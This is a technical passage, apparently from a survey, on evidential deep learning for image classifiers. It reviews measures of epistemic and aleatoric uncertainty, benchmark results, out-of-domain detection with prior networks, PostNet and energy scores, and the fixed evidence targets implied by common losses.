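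Researchers haven't settled on one epistemic measure. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, listed sixteen evidential methods, ten of which cover classification. Of those ten, six use the sum of the concentration parameters, three use mutual information and one uses the entropy of the Dirichlet. The choice matters less for tasks that need only a ranking, such as spotting out-of-domain images, than for interpreting a value such as 0.193 as an amount of uncertainty.

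### What K numbers cannot hold

No formula can recover a distinction that the parameters don't contain. Of the K numbers in a Dirichlet, K − 1 fix the mean and the last fixes S. If a crossed 7 gives little evidence because the training set had few of them, and a cat gives little evidence because it isn't a digit, both come out close to Dir(1, …, 1). Every measure in the table then gives them the same score. Separating them takes information from outside the Dirichlet, for instance about how common such images were in training. (And low S signals scarce data only if training gives S that meaning.)

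The standard design also can't represent some states of partial knowledge. Suppose an image is certainly not a 4, but nothing indicates whether it is a 1 or a 7. With α = e + 1, the parameter for the 4 can't fall below 1, so lowering its mean probability to 0.01 requires S = 100. The other two classes then get 49.5 each, and the standard deviation of either probability is only 0.05. The Dirichlet therefore represents strong evidence for a 50/50 split, even though the split is unknown. Representing that ignorance would require a belief mass for the set {1, 7}, which evidential networks don't have.

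### Do the parts have to add up?

The entropy split is mathematically correct, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) question whether its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, they list properties that such measures should have and show that the entropy-based ones lack several of them.

One property is that total uncertainty should grow when a distribution spreads out around the same mean. The entropy of the mean doesn't, as the first row of the table shows. Another is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for the uniform distribution, which normally represents complete ignorance. Mutual information doesn't have this property. If a learner is sure that an image type is either always a 1 or always a 7, and gives each possibility a probability of one half, the mutual information is 0.693, compared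 with 0.193 for the uniform distribution. This order makes sense for a measure of information, because a single label would remove all the uncertainty in the first case and very little in the second, but it seems the wrong way round for a measure of ignorance. A network with α = e + 1 can't output a distribution concentrated at two corners, so this problem affects ensembles more than evidential classifiers.

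Another proposed requirement is that moving a distribution without changing its spread should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Mutual information fails this requirement too. Two ensemble members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that predict 0.05 and 0.25 have 0.042, although both pairs are 0.2 apart. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since the predictions in the second pair differ by a factor of five.

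Wimmer and colleagues' objection to the aleatoric term is harder to answer. The expected entropy is an average over the learner's beliefs, and those beliefs are partly wrong whenever epistemic uncertainty remains. With Dir(1, 1), the learner knows only that the true entropy lies between 0 and 0.693. Reporting the expected entropy of 0.500 suggests knowledge that the learner doesn't have, and this figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. Wimmer and colleagues therefore doubt that an additive split is meaningful, since the aleatoric estimate is computed from the same beliefs whose unreliability the epistemic estimate is meant to measure.

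One response still treats total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but measures the total differently. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption that the averaged prediction equals the true model's prediction. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) sets out a grid of alternatives. The model that makes the prediction may be a single model, the average of all models or a randomly drawn model, and the same three options are available for approximating the true model.

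In one cell of that grid, the predictor and the truth are independent random draws and the score is cross-entropy. For a Dirichlet, the total is then Σ_k m_k [ψ(S) − ψ(α_k)], and subtracting the expected entropy leaves an epistemic part of exactly (K − 1)/S. The total is 1.000 for Dir(1, 1) (0.500 aleatoric and 0.500 epistemic) and 0.698 for Dir(50, 50) (0.688 aleatoric and 0.010 epistemic), so it separates the two images. The epistemic part is the average KL divergence between two draws from the Dirichlet. It also equals the vacuity multiplied by (K − 1)/K, which gives vacuity a meaning in ordinary probability theory. But the aleatoric part remains the expected entropy, so the harder objection still applies.

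Other papers have stopped using entropy. In response to the criticism, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposed measuring uncertainty separately for each label.

Another defence of mutual information is that it was never meant as a general measure of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues themselves note that it entered the field through active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to have labelled so that it learns as much as possible from each label. Recent results don't give it much support there either. When Hofman and colleagues ran active learning on two tabular data sets, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well. They suspect this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful.

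### A benchmark for disentanglement

The theoretical dispute does not settle how badly the split works in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (NeurIPS 2024). They reimplemented nineteen methods, including the evidential network of Sensoy and colleagues and a second evidential method called PostNet, and evaluated them on thirteen tasks. The ImageNet comparison covers eighteen methods because one was too unstable on that dataset. They trained each of the eighteen for 50 epochs from the same pretrained 50-layer network, with five random seeds each.

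Twelve of the methods output a distribution over class probabilities, so the entropy split applies to them. It did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well, because its two scores, expected entropy and mutual information, ranked images similarly. Their rank correlation on ImageNet ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 and was highest for the evidential network. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. A second formula, based on a generalised bias-variance decomposition, gave similar results.

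Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images may also be rare. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the aleatoric score with the entropy of several annotators' votes for each image. Its correlation with the methods' epistemic scores was at most 0.45. They conclude that the formulas are at fault, not the data. But 0.45 is an unreliable upper limit, because annotators' votes are a noisy measure of class overlap, and such noise would lower even a truly high correlation. For almost all methods, even the best uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the votes.

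Their cross-tests are more convincing. Expected entropy almost always did better than mutual information at recognising corrupted images, which should be an epistemic task, while mutual information predicted annotator disagreement notably well. They also found one pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15, the entropy of an ordinary softmax network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each class. The Mahalanobis score was the best at spotting corrupted images and was unrelated to annotator disagreement. But its detector had been trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its lead vanished at the next severity level.

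The evidential network's results varied with the task. Among the eighteen methods, it ranked first at placing wrong predictions above correct ones and at matching annotator disagreement, tenth in calibration, and eleventh at both detecting corrupted images and abstaining. It did poorly at abstaining because that measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which was lower than its rivals'. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods at similar accuracy, the evidential methods lost their advantage in ranking errors. The rankings also somewhat overstate performance, because each method that outputs a distribution used whichever of up to fourteen scores worked best for the task.

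The formulas probably explain the near-perfect correlation. When nearly all the evidence goes to one class, the expected entropy and the mutual information both depend mainly on the amount of evidence, as do the vacuity and the highest probability. With ten classes, raising the evidence for one class from 0 to 40 lowers the expected entropy from 1.93 to 0.79 and the mutual information from 0.37 to 0.08.

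Training may add to the effect. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the KL penalty removes evidence wherever classes overlap, so that S falls for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. In some of their text classifiers, S alone identified a document's class about as accurately as the full model did. This signal was weak or absent in two related methods that train on out-of-domain examples. The penalty probably does not fully explain the effect on ImageNet, where Mucsányi and colleagues had to cap its weight at 0.001 because the usual weight of 1 stopped the network from learning.

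### Replications and challenges

Later work has mostly confirmed the correlation but disputed what it means. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of up to 91% between the two scores in a very different application. The correlation fell when the researchers removed the forecasts with the highest total uncertainty, which they took as a sign that the models had learned to distinguish the two kinds. The drop doesn't establish this, because cutting off one end of the range lowers most correlations, even between two noisy copies of the same quantity.

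De Jong and colleagues argued in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) that each score should follow its own kind of uncertainty and not the other kind. One of their experiments varies the size of the training set, which should change the epistemic score but not the aleatoric score. The aleatoric scores followed aleatoric uncertainty almost perfectly, but both scores also responded substantially to the other kind of uncertainty. The entropy split still had the lowest overall error of the splits they compared, so its failings are not a reason to prefer the alternative they tested.

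The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) interprets the benchmark as evidence that nobody can separate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. It recommends combining separate estimators and rejecting a prediction if any one of them flags it. This recommendation fits the results better than the general claim. Even if two scores computed from the same distribution are almost identical, scores from different sources can still differ, as the pair with a correlation of 0.15 did.

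The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also work as intended. Hofman and colleagues fed a stream of data to a random forest that updated after every example, then abruptly changed the inputs. The epistemic score rose sharply, then fell back as the forest learned the new region, while the aleatoric score stayed high because the new labels were noisy. This is only one example, and the forest kept learning, whereas an evidential classifier's weights are fixed when it is given a new kind of image.

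A more basic problem is that some errors don't affect the spread. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), another position paper, tested eight methods on synthetic data. Their epistemic scores fell as the training set grew, as they should. But the models' systematic error, or bias, was often larger than the epistemic score and largely unrelated to it.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) includes the model's bias in its definition of epistemic uncertainty. It starts from a reference distribution, independent of the model under test, over the functions that remain plausible given the data. Total uncertainty is the model's expected loss under this distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if the true function were known. Epistemic uncertainty is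 the remainder, which consists of the spread of the plausible functions and the gap between their average and the model's prediction.

Suppose the data justify only Dir(1, 1) for an image, but a network outputs Dir(41, 1). Under the cross-entropy loss, the spread of Dir(1, 1) contributes 0.19 and the gap between the two distributions' mean predictions contributes 1.19, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 1.38. The mutual information of the network's own Dirichlet is only 0.01. On this account, an additive split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound, and the error comes from computing both parts from the network's Dirichlet, which may itself be unreliable.

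Computing these quantities requires data with a known origin, so Wizgall and colleagues combined real inputs from 13 data sets with artificial targets. Of the 17 methods they tested, two based on Gaussian processes came closest to the true values. Most of the others captured the spread but not the bias. Wizgall and colleagues also object to judging epistemic scores by out-of-domain detection, as most benchmarks do, because success or failure at detection does not show whether a score is correct. All their tasks are regression, so evidential classifiers have not yet been tested this way.

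## How inputs from outside the training domain are detected

A classifier's loss depends only on its outputs for the training images. If a network trains only on digits, the loss doesn't specify how much evidence it should assign to a photograph of a cat, so that amount depends on how the network extrapolates.

An evidential classifier can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. Take a toy network with a single input x and two classes, which outputs exp(2x) units of evidence for one class and exp(−2x) for the other. Suppose its training inputs all lay between −2 and 2. At x = 0, midway between the classes, the vacuity is 0.5, and at x = 2 it is 0.04. At x = 10, far outside the training range, the evidence is 485 million units and the vacuity is practically zero. Replacing the exponential with ReLU slows this growth but doesn't reverse it. Real networks are more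 complicated, but Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, report that confidence also increased with distance from the training data in prior networks trained without real out-of-domain images.

### Training on foreign examples

The most direct remedy is to include out-of-domain inputs in training. The prior network of Malinin and Gales is trained on labelled in-domain images and a second set of out-of-domain images. The target is a narrow Dirichlet near the corner of the correct class for each in-domain image, and the flat Dirichlet for every out-of-domain image. In the version described in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, the in-domain target has a parameter of β + 1 for the correct class, with β = 100 for instance, and 1 for every other class. The loss is the average KL divergence between target and output on in-domain images, plus γ times the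 same average on out-of-domain images. The researcher sets both β and γ by hand.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. The forward divergence, KL[target ‖ output], is large when the output has almost no density where the target has a lot. The reverse divergence, KL[output ‖ target], is large when the output puts density where the target has almost none.

The choice of divergence makes little difference for a clear digit, but it is decisive for the hooked stroke. Suppose half of such strokes in the training set are labeled 1 and half are labeled 7, and ignore the other digits. The targets are then Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101), and the network must fit both with one output. Minimizing the forward divergence makes the output cover both corners, which gives Dir(0.21, 0.21), with most of its density near the corners and least in the middle. Minimizing the reverse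 divergence gives the average of the two parameter vectors, Dir(51, 51), which has a narrow peak at 50/50.

| Image and training | α | S | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked stroke, forward | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 | −1.9 |
| Hooked stroke, reverse | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 | −1.6 |
| Foreign image, either | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 | 0 |

When a prior network is trained with the forward KL divergence, mutual information can be higher for ambiguous inputs from inside the training domain than for inputs from outside it. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* reports this failure on artificial data with three overlapping classes, where mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the domain. Training with the reverse KL divergence made it low throughout the domain and high outside.

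The same effect would explain an odd result from 2018. Malinin and Gales added strong noise to MNIST digits in both training and testing, and measured how well a forward-trained network separated them from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The AUROC was 22.3% using mutual information, far below chance, but 99.8% using differential entropy, which avoids the problem because it peaks at the flat Dirichlet.

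Forward training also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the error rate was 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 7.5% with the reverse loss. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* reports no forward-training results for CIFAR-100. The table shows the paper's detection results as AUROC in per cent, with mutual information as the detection score. The CIFAR-10 networks used CIFAR-100 as their out-of-domain training set, and the CIFAR-100 networks used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

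| Training domain | Foreign test images | Ensemble of five | Forward prior network | Reverse prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.5 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 93.2 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.9 | – | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 85.6 | – | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | – | 57.8 |

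In the last row, the prior network did little better than chance at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contain similar small photographs of different things. The ensemble, which was trained without foreign images, did much better. The paper attributes the prior network's poor result to the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of foreign training images rather than to the loss. That is plausible, but it means the method needs foreign examples that resemble the ones it will receive in use, and a practitioner often doesn't know what those will be. Charpentier and colleagues call the approach hopeless in principle because no finite set of examples can characterise everything outside a domain.

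The method is also hard to reproduce. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained a reverse prior network on CIFAR-10 with the same foreign set, CIFAR-100. When it used mutual information to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, its AUROC was 72.6%, compared with 98.2% in the original paper. They traced such discrepancies to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch of images. Detection improved when they removed these layers. This is a serious practical limitation because most large networks have them.

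### Adversarial images as the foreign set

*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* also uses adversarial images as out-of-domain training examples, but gives them a different target. The network should still recognise the correct class, but with little confidence, so the target uses β = 1, which gives the correct class a Dirichlet parameter of 2 and every other class a parameter of 1. With ten classes, the mean probability of the correct class is then only 0.18.

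An attacker can fool an ordinary classifier by changing only the relative sizes of the logits. To fool a prior network without being detected, the attacker must also keep their absolute sizes the same, because these determine S. Malinin and Gales tested this with attackers who knew about the detector and tried to switch the prediction to the second most likely class while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. They measured a joint success rate, which combines fooling the classifier with evading detection and has a maximum of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 optimisation steps, the rate was 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5 against an ordinary network, a conventionally adversarially trained network, and dropout versions of both.

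The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Attacks built on a separately trained copy of the prior network failed completely on both data sets, so the successful attacks required access to the network itself. All the attacks limited how much any single pixel could change. An attacker who changes a few pixels a lot might do better, but the paper leaves such attacks for later work.

### Generating foreign examples

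If no suitable images from outside the training domain are available, a generative model can make them. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (2021) describes one such method, which Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2020. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A generator learns to perturb the codes of training images, and the perturbed codes produce out-of-domain examples on which the classifier learns to be uncertain. Because each example starts from a training image, it can lie close to the edge of the domain, a region that a collection of unrelated photographs may not cover.

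However, generated examples don't necessarily solve the problem of foreign images that resemble the training images. *UQGAN* (2022) describes a related method that trains a classifier with a conditional generative adversarial network, which generates images of a requested class. Trained on 100 classes of TinyImageNet, the classifier separated them from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 65.4% for an ordinary network using entropy and 73.5% for an ensemble. But on the other 100 classes of TinyImageNet, which are the same kind of photograph as the training images, it scored 59.2%, close to the ordinary network's 58.7% and slightly below the ensemble's 60.7%.

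### Evidence from a density estimate

Charpentier and colleagues wanted a network that needs no foreign examples. Their posterior network, PostNet, estimates how common an input's features are in the training data and makes the evidence proportional to that estimate. First, an encoder network compresses the image into a short vector of features, z. For each class y, a separate model then estimates the probability density p(z|y) of those features among training images of that class. The evidence for class y is

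e_y = N · p(y) · p(z|y)

where N is the number of training images and p(y) is the share that belong to class y. As in the standard design, α = e + 1.

Suppose the training set contains 6,000 sevens. If the density for sevens is 0.05 at the features of a typical 7, the evidence is 300. A crossed 7 might have a density of 0.001 and receive 6 units, while a cat with a density of one in ten million would receive almost none. The density models are normalising flows, which turn a simple distribution such as a Gaussian into a complicated one through a series of invertible steps, so the density at any point has an exact formula. Because each density integrates to one, the evidence for sevens adds up to exactly 6,000 over the whole feature space, and raising it in one region means lowering it elsewhere. The toy network with its 485 million units did not have this constraint.

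PostNet trains the encoder and the flows together. Its loss is the expected cross-entropy minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's differential entropy, and subtracting the entropy favors broader distributions. Charpentier and colleagues estimate the density of compressed features rather than raw pixels because density models of whole images had sometimes failed to distinguish images in the training domain from those outside it.

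*Natural Posterior Network* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the formula N · p(y) · p(z|y) as N · p(z) · p(y|z). Its model, NatPN, therefore needs only one flow for all classes to set the total evidence, and a separate output divides that total among them. PostNet needs one flow per class, which becomes awkward with many classes. NatPN also extends to regression and predicting counts.

The evidence is calculated from a density, which depends on the scale of the feature space, so it is not an exact count of similar training images. If an encoder with six features places the training images ten times closer together along each feature, every density rises by a factor of a million, although the number of images is unchanged. Batch normalisation after the encoder, which Charpentier and colleagues added to make training more stable, limits how much the encoder can change the scale but does not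 fix it completely.

A worse problem is that the guarantee applies to features, not images. The encoder learns to keep whatever helps tell the classes apart, and it may discard what distinguishes a cat from a 7. The cat's features could then land among those of the sevens, where the density is high. Shen and colleagues observed this when they trained PostNet with just two features so that they could plot them. The flows assigned high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the features of the foreign images overlapped with those of the familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. An encoder with more features might keep more of the relevant information, but estimating the density also gets harder as the number of features grows.

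### Total evidence as an energy score

None of this explains why evidential networks without foreign examples or density models often detect foreign images fairly well. Shen and colleagues propose that such networks work like an existing kind of detector, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and which uses an ordinary softmax classifier. The detector uses the free energy of the input, a term from physics for minus the logarithm of the softmax function's denominator:

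F = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Training pushes the free energy F below a margin m_in for images from the training domain and above a higher margin m_out for images from outside it, while cross-entropy loss trains the network to predict the class. An evidential network has α_k in place of exp(z_k), so its free energy is −log S. Its vacuity is K · exp(F), so vacuity and free energy rank images in the same order.

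The two objectives are shown side by side below. Here y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, p_y is the probability of that class, and ν is the evidence in the target. Each entry is averaged over the relevant images.

| Images | Evidential objective (reverse KL) | Energy-based objective |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1 + νy)] | −log p_y + τ · max(0, F − m_in)² |
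| Foreign | γ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1)] | τ · max(0, m_out − F)² |

The weights τ and γ play similar roles, and the margins correspond to m_in = −log ν and m_out = −log K. With ν = 10,000 and ten classes, they are −9.2 and −2.3. A familiar image with S = 5,000 has an energy of −8.5 and a penalty of 0.5 (before the weight τ). A foreign image with S = 500 has an energy of −6.2 and a penalty of 15.3. Shen and colleagues state that both margins must be positive, which contradicts their own formulas, but only the order of the margins matters here. The objectives differ in that the energy loss is zero once an image has passed its margin, whereas the KL divergence also pulls S back down if it overshoots the target.

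On this reading, S is a detection score whose scale the researcher chooses. The loss leads the network to output about ν units of evidence for a familiar image, regardless of how many images it trained on. The parallel weakens the case for interpreting S as an amount of knowledge, but it does not make S a bad detector.

Under this interpretation, a larger target should also help, because it would widen the gap in evidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. In losses that add a penalty of weight λ for departing from the flat Dirichlet, the target is ν = 1/λ. Shen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the target evidence ranged from 10,000 down to 10. They then tested detection on house numbers, clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blurring, pixel permutation and contrast changes. Smaller values of λ consistently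 gave a better average AUROC, though the paper shows these results only as curves. The results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that dropping the KL penalty improved detection, although that penalty had a slightly different form.

Charpentier and colleagues, in contrast, had found PostNet fairly insensitive to this weight, and chose 0.00001. In Shen and colleagues' terms, that sets a target of 100,000 units of evidence for a single image, more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence is a count of observations.

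Shen and colleagues also tested whether the Dirichlet divergence itself matters. They replaced it with the squared difference between log α and the logarithm of the target parameters, a loss with no probabilistic justification, and detection was about as good as before. All the methods, then, train the network to produce a large sum of α on in-domain images. When the loss has no term for out-of-domain images, their smaller sum depends on how the network extrapolates.

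### Do foreign examples and density models help?

Shen and colleagues compared the remedies by training each method on CIFAR-10 with the same base network. One of the methods, belief matching, combines the expected cross-entropy with a KL penalty towards the flat Dirichlet, and uses no out-of-domain training examples or density model. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five runs, with differential entropy as the score.

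| Method | Addition | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | None | 97.0 | 93.3 | 87.7 | 98.3 |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | None | 96.5 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 98.8 |
| Reverse prior network | Foreign examples | 77.6 | 82.7 | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| PostNet | Density per class | 95.5 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 97.8 |
| NatPN | Single density | 67.0 | 60.6 | 54.6 | 69.7 |

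Neither addition brought a clear advantage, and the two methods that used neither were among the best. The batch normalisation problem lowers the prior network's scores, so they probably understate how much foreign examples can help. With CIFAR-100 as the training domain, the prior network performed about as well as belief matching. NatPN's results are poor enough to suggest problems with its training as well as its design. With mutual information as the uncertainty measure, its AUROC against house numbers was 17.8%, meaning it usually assigned more uncertainty to a familiar image than to a house number.

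The same additions made a clear difference on artificial data. Shen and colleagues trained the methods on three clusters of points in a plane and mapped the uncertainty around them. Belief matching could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, while the prior network, PostNet and NatPN did far better. A plane is an easy case, though, because out-of-domain training points can surround the data and an encoder has little information to discard from two coordinates. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and no set of out-of-domain images can surround the in-domain ones in a space with that many dimensions.

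## What the training objective makes the network learn

A researcher can choose roughly how much evidence an evidential network gives to familiar images. Shen and colleagues derived an exact result for a large group of evidential losses. They found the Dirichlet distribution that minimises the average loss, assuming unlimited training data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. This distribution depends on the true class probabilities and a constant that the researcher chooses, but not on the number of training images.

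### The target hidden in the loss

Take the loss that adds to the expected cross-entropy a penalty towards a prior Dirichlet with parameters α₀, usually all 1. For an image x with label y, it is

E[−log π_y] + λ · KL[Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀)]

where E is the average over probability vectors π drawn from the network's output, Dir(α). Images that look like x don't all carry the same label. Write η(x) for the true class probabilities, so that a share η_k of these images has label k. Averaging over the labels turns the first term into −Σ_k η_k E[log π_k].

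Dividing the loss by λ leaves its minimum where it was and multiplies the first term by ν = 1/λ. The KL divergence is itself an average, of log Dir(π; α) − log Dir(π; α₀), so the whole loss fits under one average:

E[ log Dir(π; α) − log Dir(π; α₀) − ν Σ_k η_k log π_k ]

A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the π_k. Adding νη_k log π_k to its logarithm just raises the k-th parameter by νη_k. Up to a constant, the last two terms are therefore minus the log density of Dir(α₀ + νη(x)), and the loss becomes

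KL[ Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀ + νη(x)) ] + constant

This is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best output is Dir(α₀ + νη(x)).

Suppose a certain hooked stroke is a 1 in 70% of cases and a 7 in the other 30%, and the recogniser has only these two classes. With λ = 0.1, ν is 10 and the best output is Dir(1 + 7, 1 + 3) = Dir(8, 4), which has a vacuity of 2/12, or 0.167. More training data cannot change this target. If we instead start from the flat Dirichlet and count n labelled strokes of this kind, the vacuity is 2/(2 + n), which falls from 0.667 after one stroke to 0.002 after a thousand and equals the target's 0.167 only at n = 10.

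The learned evidence does not reflect the number of labels because evidential training adds the KL penalty once for every image. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior after n labels minimises the sum of n expected cross-entropies and a single KL term, so the labels gradually outweigh the prior. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) discusses this connection between Bayes' rule and minimisation. With one KL term per image, the balance between labels and prior stays fixed as labels accumulate. Setting the KL weight λ to 1/n would restore the count, but n would have to be the number of training images that resemble the given image, which varies from image to image and is unknown for photographs.

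### Uncertainties that follow λ

Both kinds of uncertainty now depend on a training setting, λ. The table gives the best output for the 70/30 stroke at four values of λ.

| λ | Best output | Vacuity | Mutual information (epistemic) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | 0.667 | 0.140 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 4) | 0.167 | 0.040 | 0.597 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 31) | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.609 |
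| 0.001 | Dir(701, 301) | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.611 |

With unlimited data the epistemic columns should be zero in every row, and at no fixed λ are they. The aleatoric column should be 0.611 throughout, the entropy of a 70/30 split, because the strokes overlap to the same degree whatever the researcher does. The error there is small once λ is small, so it's the less troubling of the two in practice. (The mean of the distribution moves with λ as well, which matters for calibration.)

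Shen and colleagues tested both predictions. They trained several evidential methods on samples of different sizes and measured the average mutual information on held-out data. Test accuracy rose with sample size, while mutual information stayed almost constant. When they varied λ instead, the expected entropy changed with it. Both patterns appeared on real data and on artificial two-dimensional clusters. Mutual information that barely changes with sample size can't help someone decide whether to buy more labelled images.

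The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimised loss, which a real network never has, but its conclusion about the amount of evidence still holds. A network that memorised its training set would have one label per stroke, so its target would be Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11). The Dirichlet strength S is 12 in both cases, just as for Dir(8, 4). The rare crossed 7 therefore has the same target strength as the most common 7 in the collection. S can still differ between familiar images, but only because the network falls short of its target by different amounts.

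### Which losses the result covers

Three losses with quite different justifications share the target Dir(1 + νη(x)) on familiar images. The first is the reverse-KL loss of the prior network, where the researcher sets ν directly. The second is belief matching, which has exactly the form used in the derivation. The third, used in PostNet and NatPN, rewards high differential entropy instead of penalising distance from a flat Dirichlet. The two are equivalent because the KL divergence from Dir(α) to the flat Dirichlet is minus the differential entropy of Dir(α) minus log (K − 1)!, and the last term is a constant.

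The theorem does not cover the forward-KL prior network, whose output for a hooked stroke spreads towards both corners. It also does not cover Fisher-EDL, a later method that weights the squared error by a quantity computed from the predicted Dirichlet. This weighting makes the "constant" in the derivation depend on the network's output, so that term can't be ignored.

Shen and colleagues bring the 2018 loss of Sensoy and colleagues into their framework by treating the squared error as a Gaussian likelihood. The loss then also has a fixed target, but one without a closed formula. They also apply the KL penalty to the full Dirichlet, whereas the original loss first resets the true class's parameter to 1, and this changes the outcome considerably. For an image that always has the label 1, the original penalty never applies to the evidence for a 1, so the loss keeps falling as that evidence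 grows and no best Dirichlet exists. For the 70/30 stroke, the penalty applies to the evidence for a 1 in 30% of cases. At the full penalty weight of 1, minimising the original loss numerically gives roughly Dir(1.9, 1), with a vacuity of 0.70.

So even with unlimited data, the 2018 method would output near-maximal epistemic uncertainty for a stroke whose class probabilities the training set determines perfectly. This agrees with the finding of Davies and colleagues that the penalty removes evidence wherever classes overlap. The fault differs from the one in the theorem, where S is the same for every familiar image. Here S varies with class overlap, even though it was supposed to be separate from it.

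### Collapse without a penalty

Without a penalty (λ = 0), the formula gives an infinite ν, and the best Dirichlet shrinks to a single point. Bengs and colleagues reached the same result in 2022 by a different argument. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex functions of π, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean of a distribution is never higher than the average loss over the distribution. A network that averages its loss over a Dirichlet can therefore always do at least as well by concentrating all the density at the mean.

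If a coin has come up heads N₁ times in N tosses, the loss favours a Dirichlet of unlimited strength centred at N₁/N, whatever N is. One head in two tosses therefore produces the same certainty as 1,000 heads in 2,000. The loss has no minimum, because every increase in strength lowers it further.

The fault is in averaging the loss over the network's distribution of class probabilities, which rewards the network for narrowing that distribution. The same thing happens in ordinary classification if we score a classifier by drawing a class at random from its predicted probabilities and counting an error whenever that class is wrong. Even if the true split is 70/30, the classifier scores best by putting probability 1 on the more likely class.

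Bengs and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty about data. Estimating a distribution over probability vectors in the usual statistical way requires a sample of probability vectors. No such sample can exist, because a stroke of a given shape has a single fixed true vector, and only the learner's knowledge of it varies. They infer that learning at this level has to be Bayesian, with a prior that influences how much uncertainty is left.

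They also proposed two conditions for a faithful method. Its expected uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and its distribution should shrink to a point in the limit. They claimed that a method breaks the first condition if it has no penalty or if λ is too small, and breaks the second if λ is too large.

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the two claims about positive λ. As a Dirichlet shrinks to a point, its differential entropy falls to −∞, but the proofs set the entropy of the point to 0. Complete collapse therefore appears possible when λ is small. With the correct value, any λ above zero rules out complete collapse, so the claim about small values fails. The claim about large values becomes stronger, because the fixed target violates the second condition at every positive λ. The criticism still holds, but the fault in lightly penalised networks is an arbitrary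 finite width rather than collapse.

### Could a better loss fix it?

The discussion so far covers only particular losses, and another might still work. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) investigated whether any loss could be minimized by representing epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

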